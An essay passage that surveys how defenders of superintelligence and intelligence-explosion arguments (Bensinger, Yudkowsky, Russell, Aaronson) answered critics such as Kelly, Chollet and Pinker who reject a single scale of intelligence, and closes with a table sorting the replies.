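On The Technium, Kelly cites Bostrom's book for the "literal, single-dimension, linear graph" that he attacks. The link on the words "way Nick Bostrom" leads to an image file on Google's Blogger service, not to a page of the book. Readers who follow it don't see the discussion around Bostrom's own drawing, including the endnote where Bostrom calls one dimension a simplification.

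Kelly's attribution of the drawing is still fair, because Bostrom's book does contain a line of minds from mouse to Einstein. But the link is a poor guide to what Bostrom thought the line showed. Urban, whose staircase had been popular for two years, would have been a better target.

### Two replies to Davis

Rob Bensinger's 2015 reply for MIRI mainly denies the charge against Bostrom. Bensinger says Bostrom expects a fast or moderate explosion without assuming, except in a toy model, that intelligence is a "well-defined scalar value". This is mostly right about what Bostrom believes, but it doesn't refute Davis's complaint that the argument is weaker without the toy model.

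Bensinger's restatement does more to answer that complaint. He uses Chalmers's version of the argument, with programming ability in place of intelligence, and proposes five questions:

1. Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves?
2. How much of the improvement will come from a skill, such as programming, that can be used to raise itself?
3. Will gains in that skill speed up, or will they keep stalling?
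4. Will the other abilities that matter improve along with it, or lag far behind?
5. Will the whole process take decades, months or hours?

Someone who thinks intelligence has fifty dimensions could try to answer all five. The fourth shows what is lost in the restatement. On a single scale, getting better at programming would automatically mean getting better at everything else, whereas Bensinger has to leave open whether it would.

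He goes further than his defence of Bostrom requires when he writes that he can't think of an obvious reason to expect a number as informative as g for general AI, especially in its early stages. Later studies found strong general factors in language models' test scores, so he was more sceptical of a single number than the evidence now warrants, at least for comparing models with one another.

Bensinger also returns to a single scale in his own reply. Davis had pointed out that elephants don't dominate mice, and Bensinger answers that some of Bostrom's routes to superintelligence "look orders of magnitude larger" than Einstein's advantage over the village idiot. His main evidence is that a machine could think a million times faster than a brain. But Einstein's advantage, unlike speed, has no units, so we can't say how many times larger one is than the other.

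Another reader of Bostrom, who had posted a reply to Davis online a little earlier, conceded more. This reader was sure that Bostrom didn't believe intelligence was one number, but asked whether his main models relied on that assumption anyway. The reader concluded that Bostrom's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion would have been stronger if it had included models with several dimensions.

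The reader suggested treating intelligence as a vector, or list of numbers, and giving each ability its own recalcitrance. Suppose 10 units of effort a year go into programming, which has a recalcitrance of 2, and another 10 into persuasion, which has a recalcitrance of 20. Programming then improves by 5 units a year and persuasion by 0.5. If better programming increases the effort that goes into both, both improve faster, though persuasion gains only a tenth as much. But if extra effort also depends on persuasion, perhaps because the project has to win over investors, slow progress in persuasion can hold back programming.

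The reader still expected a fast takeoff unless some bottleneck of this kind prevented it. That is sensible, but most of what Thorstad and other critics of the explosion argument dispute falls under that condition. A model with several dimensions can represent the bottlenecks, but it doesn't show whether they will occur.

### Chimpanzees and octopuses

Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet on MIRI's website is the most detailed of these exchanges. He writes that he once spoke of a "seed AI" that rewrites itself, but would now discuss "capability gain", the way a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation.

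Chollet had argued that the no free lunch theorem rules out general intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with an example about predicting coin flips. One program always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

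(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. After a couple of hundred flips of the 73-percent coin, it predicts about as well as the first program, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads each time. A person can spot the pattern, which neither program can do, and then predict almost every flip.

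Yudkowsky concludes that methods can be informally ordered from less to more general, at least when the differences are large. This ranks them without using a single number. His example works because each method can eventually do nearly everything the one before it can. The same approach wouldn't rank two programs that each recognised patterns the other missed, which is the case Kelly cares about.

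For most of the reply, Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's arguments don't also show that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees. Chollet says intelligence depends on its environment, and Yudkowsky answers that the same is true of chimps. Chollet says a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and Yudkowsky answers that human brains evidently overcame that problem. Yudkowsky responds to the claim that nobody is smarter than an octopus in any absolute sense by writing that "we have nuclear weapons and octopodes don't". He doesn't mind if Chollet prefers not to call the difference a gap in intelligence.

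Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that we can infer little about what is possible from the range of intelligence among humans. No human could have worked out alone how to play Go and then beaten the best players, who drew on centuries of accumulated knowledge. The program AlphaGo Zero did so after three days of playing against itself.

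This disproves the rule that nothing can far exceed the best human, but it is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's next claim. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't teach itself scientific reasoning in the same way. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one. A program that tried to teach itself medicine or diplomacy would have no such reliable way to check its results.

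Yudkowsky also names a fallacy, "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, he says, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit.

In October 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly more briefly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. He accepts much of the criticism and calls it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine.

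Russell then observes that a machine might exceed humans on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. He calls this a rather strong assumption and says he doesn't need it. He points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's argument people aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", whose survival depends on us. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the same passage.

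Kelly could consistently accept Russell's conclusion, since he already denies that anyone can rank animals by intelligence. But he would then have to accept that one species can control another's fate even when no ranking exists, so the claim that "smarter than humans is meaningless" would no longer be a reason to feel safe.

Russell and Yudkowsky both compare humans with other animals. The comparison shows that one kind of mind can gain enormous power over another even if intelligence has many dimensions, but not that machines will gain such power, or how quickly. The human lead over chimpanzees took millions of years to develop, and much of it depends on what people have learned from one another.

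### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a different approach with Pinker, who considered general intelligence a meaningless concept. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) admits he has "no principled definition" of either general intelligence or superintelligence, and instead gives the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster.

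Einstein took ten years to get from special relativity, published in 1905, to general relativity. At a thousand times the speed, that work would take less than four days. Aaronson then adds equally fast versions of other geniuses, all of whom can work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. If so, he says, they deserve to be called superintelligent, and whether anyone can build them is a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

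Pinker did address Aaronson's example. His first objection is that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He argues that Einstein misjudged quantum physics and thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and that producing such opinions in seconds wouldn't make them wiser. This is a fair objection to treating Einstein's intelligence as a large amount of a single quantity, but a weak one to Aaronson's example, because a machine would only need to be superb at physics to change physics.

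Pinker also argues that speeding up a search by a constant factor barely helps when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a scientist who works a thousand times faster can search theories only ten bits more complex, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Aaronson replied in the comments that this changes his example. He had assumed an AI already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the possible theories, and then made it faster. Aaronson is right, because Einstein didn't discover relativity by checking every theory in turn.

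Pinker's third objection is harder to answer. He argues that scientists also need data from particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson had already conceded that the sped-up Einstein he imagined would experience a very long wait for experimental results.

In 4gravitons' *Einstein Years* (2022), a physicist found a different weakness in the example. A century of Einstein's thinking would not have produced the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, which came from a century of work by many physicists. To repair the argument, the physicist proposed simulating a whole population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over time. This would take more computing power, but the argument would then depend on the number and variety of minds instead of the greatness of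 one.

The debate resumed in July 2022, when Aaronson passed on a question from his friend Sarah Constantin. She had pointed out that Pinker defends g as a valid measure of differences between people, and asked whether g might still make sense well beyond the highest level yet seen in a human. Pinker answered that g is like a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works or help anyone build a supercar. He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on parts of an IQ test, computers had achieved it in the 1970s, when they could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

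Pinker is right about g. He then compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognise, but which no real physiology has. Aaronson noticed in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that Pinker had moved from seeming to say that nobody could recognise a superintelligence to saying that nobody could build one.

Aaronson's answer uses a scale at first. He imagines a machine that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, which assumes the two gaps can be compared. But he soon turns to abilities, and asks what happens when machines can do "everything important that we can do, much better than we can". This description is easier to defend, though people would still have to agree on what is important.

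### Sorting the replies

When Müller's 2020 encyclopedia entry appeared, some readers who took AI risk seriously discussed it online. One thought it was unfair to Bostrom, and recalled his book explicitly saying that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence having one dimension. Another agreed with Müller that Bostrom's treatment of intelligence was vague, and thought Bostrom's definitions were only good enough to show that the danger deserved further study.

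The most recent reply is *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title and the page's first answer, "Very smart," seem to treat intelligence as a single scale. But the page also allows that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being far better than people on only one or two dimensions. It points out that groups of people have often exploited fairly small leads in science, technology or strategy.

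The table sorts the replies by their main move and gives the words that decide each case:

| Reply | Main move | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger to Davis, MIRI (2015) | Denies the attribution, then restates the argument | "at no point presupposes that 'intelligence' is a well-defined scalar value" |
| Online reply to Davis | Restates it in capabilities | "Intelligence is a vector" |
| Yudkowsky to Chollet, MIRI (2017) | Says the objection proves too much | "we have nuclear weapons and octopodes don't" |
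| Russell to Kelly (2019) | Says the objection proves too much | "By Kelly's argument, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees" |
| Online reply to Müller | Denies the attribution | Bostrom's argument "does not depend on intelligence being a one-dimensional property" |
| Constantin to Pinker (2022) | Argues on the scale | g might "continue to make sense when extrapolated" |
| Aaronson to Pinker, June 2022 | Restates it through an example | "thinking a thousand times faster" |
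| Aaronson to Pinker, July 2022 | Restates it in capabilities, after using a scale | "everything important that we can do, much better than we can" |
| If Anyone Builds It (2025) | Restates it in capabilities | "only strongly superior to humans on one or two dimensions" |

The table covers selected cases, so it can't show how common each move is among people who worry about AI. Several replies also combine more than one move. Russell's remark about exceeding humans on all relevant dimensions would count as a restatement if he had relied on it, as Felten relied on his example of center fielders.

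Only Constantin's question depends on a single scale. The others work without one, even where a phrase such as Bensinger's "orders of magnitude" suggests the writer still pictures intelligence as a line. The popular versions, however, do need a scale. Urban needs the staircase to say how far above us a machine could be, and Son needs a unit of intelligence for his factor of 10,000.

### Did the critics answer the restated version?

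Pinker answered, at least in part, when Aaronson asked about machines that do everything important better than people. He said that even one such task can be extremely hard, and gave the example of driving, which has a simple goal and only three kinds of control. He had expected AI to surpass people at driving years earlier, but in 2022 that still seemed "years if not decades away". He also doubted that anyone would have a reason to reproduce all of a person's abilities in one machine, and mentioned the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s and nobody built.

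Aaronson answered with the example of general-purpose computers, which let people talk to friends, play music, read books and do difficult calculations. A 19th-century sceptic told about a single device that did all this could reasonably ask why anyone would combine such different abilities, and would be right that each is hard to achieve. Aaronson concluded that much of the disagreement was about timing.

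Progress in self-driving cars has since given both Aaronson and Pinker some support. Aaronson thought in 2022 that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, were already close to matching the safety of human drivers, at least as taxis in a city that had been mapped in detail. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so this took years rather than decades. But they still operate only in selected areas, and driving wherever a person can is harder, as Pinker would expect.

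Other critics continued to attack the idea of a single scale. In February 2020, four months after Russell's article, a writer for Mind Matters repeated Kelly's case and said that superintelligence assumes a "linear apples-to-apples comparison". The writer also claimed, wrongly, that linear thinking has been rejected throughout the history of work on intelligence. Psychologists have used g to summarise people's abilities for more than a century.

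Chilson and Schwitzgebel still criticise the linear model in 2026, but their target is a widespread assumption about how AI will progress, which appears in Urban's staircase and Aschenbrenner's chart. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures. That view is compatible with Russell's reply to Kelly and with the supplement's point about one or two dimensions.

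The critics who engage most directly with the restated argument have largely stopped arguing about whether intelligence has one dimension or many. Thorstad asks whether the growth can continue, Pinker asks whether anyone would pay for such machines, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether capability has to bring power. Pointing out that Bostrom never believed in a single scale doesn't answer any of these questions.

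### When the scale is a fair shorthand

Bensinger defends using the word "intelligence" loosely, arguing that a vague word is better than a precise measure that overstates what anyone knows. This is a good defence of the word, but it counts against an IQ of 12,952, because that figure is falsely precise.

A simple way to check a claim about intelligence is to replace the single scale with a list of abilities and see how much of the claim still holds. "GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-2" holds almost completely. GPT-2 could barely count to five, GPT-4 scored above most high-school students on standard exams, and it would be difficult to find a useful task at which GPT-2 was better.

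"GPT-4 is as smart as a high schooler" is less informative. It describes performance on exams, but a high schooler can also learn to drive or keep a summer job, and GPT-4 knew far more facts than any teenager. Aschenbrenner's warning that the comparison is flawed belongs with any reproduction of the chart.

Urban's example of a machine two steps above us can be restated as the claim that humans could not understand some of its work, however well the machine explained it. People could at least test this by asking such a machine to explain a result and seeing whether any expert can follow the explanation. If none could, that would not prove the claim, because the explanation might be too long or too badly written rather than too deep.

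Urban's phrase "170,000 times more intelligent" does not correspond to any list of abilities, and his readers would have learned just as much from a figure ten times larger.
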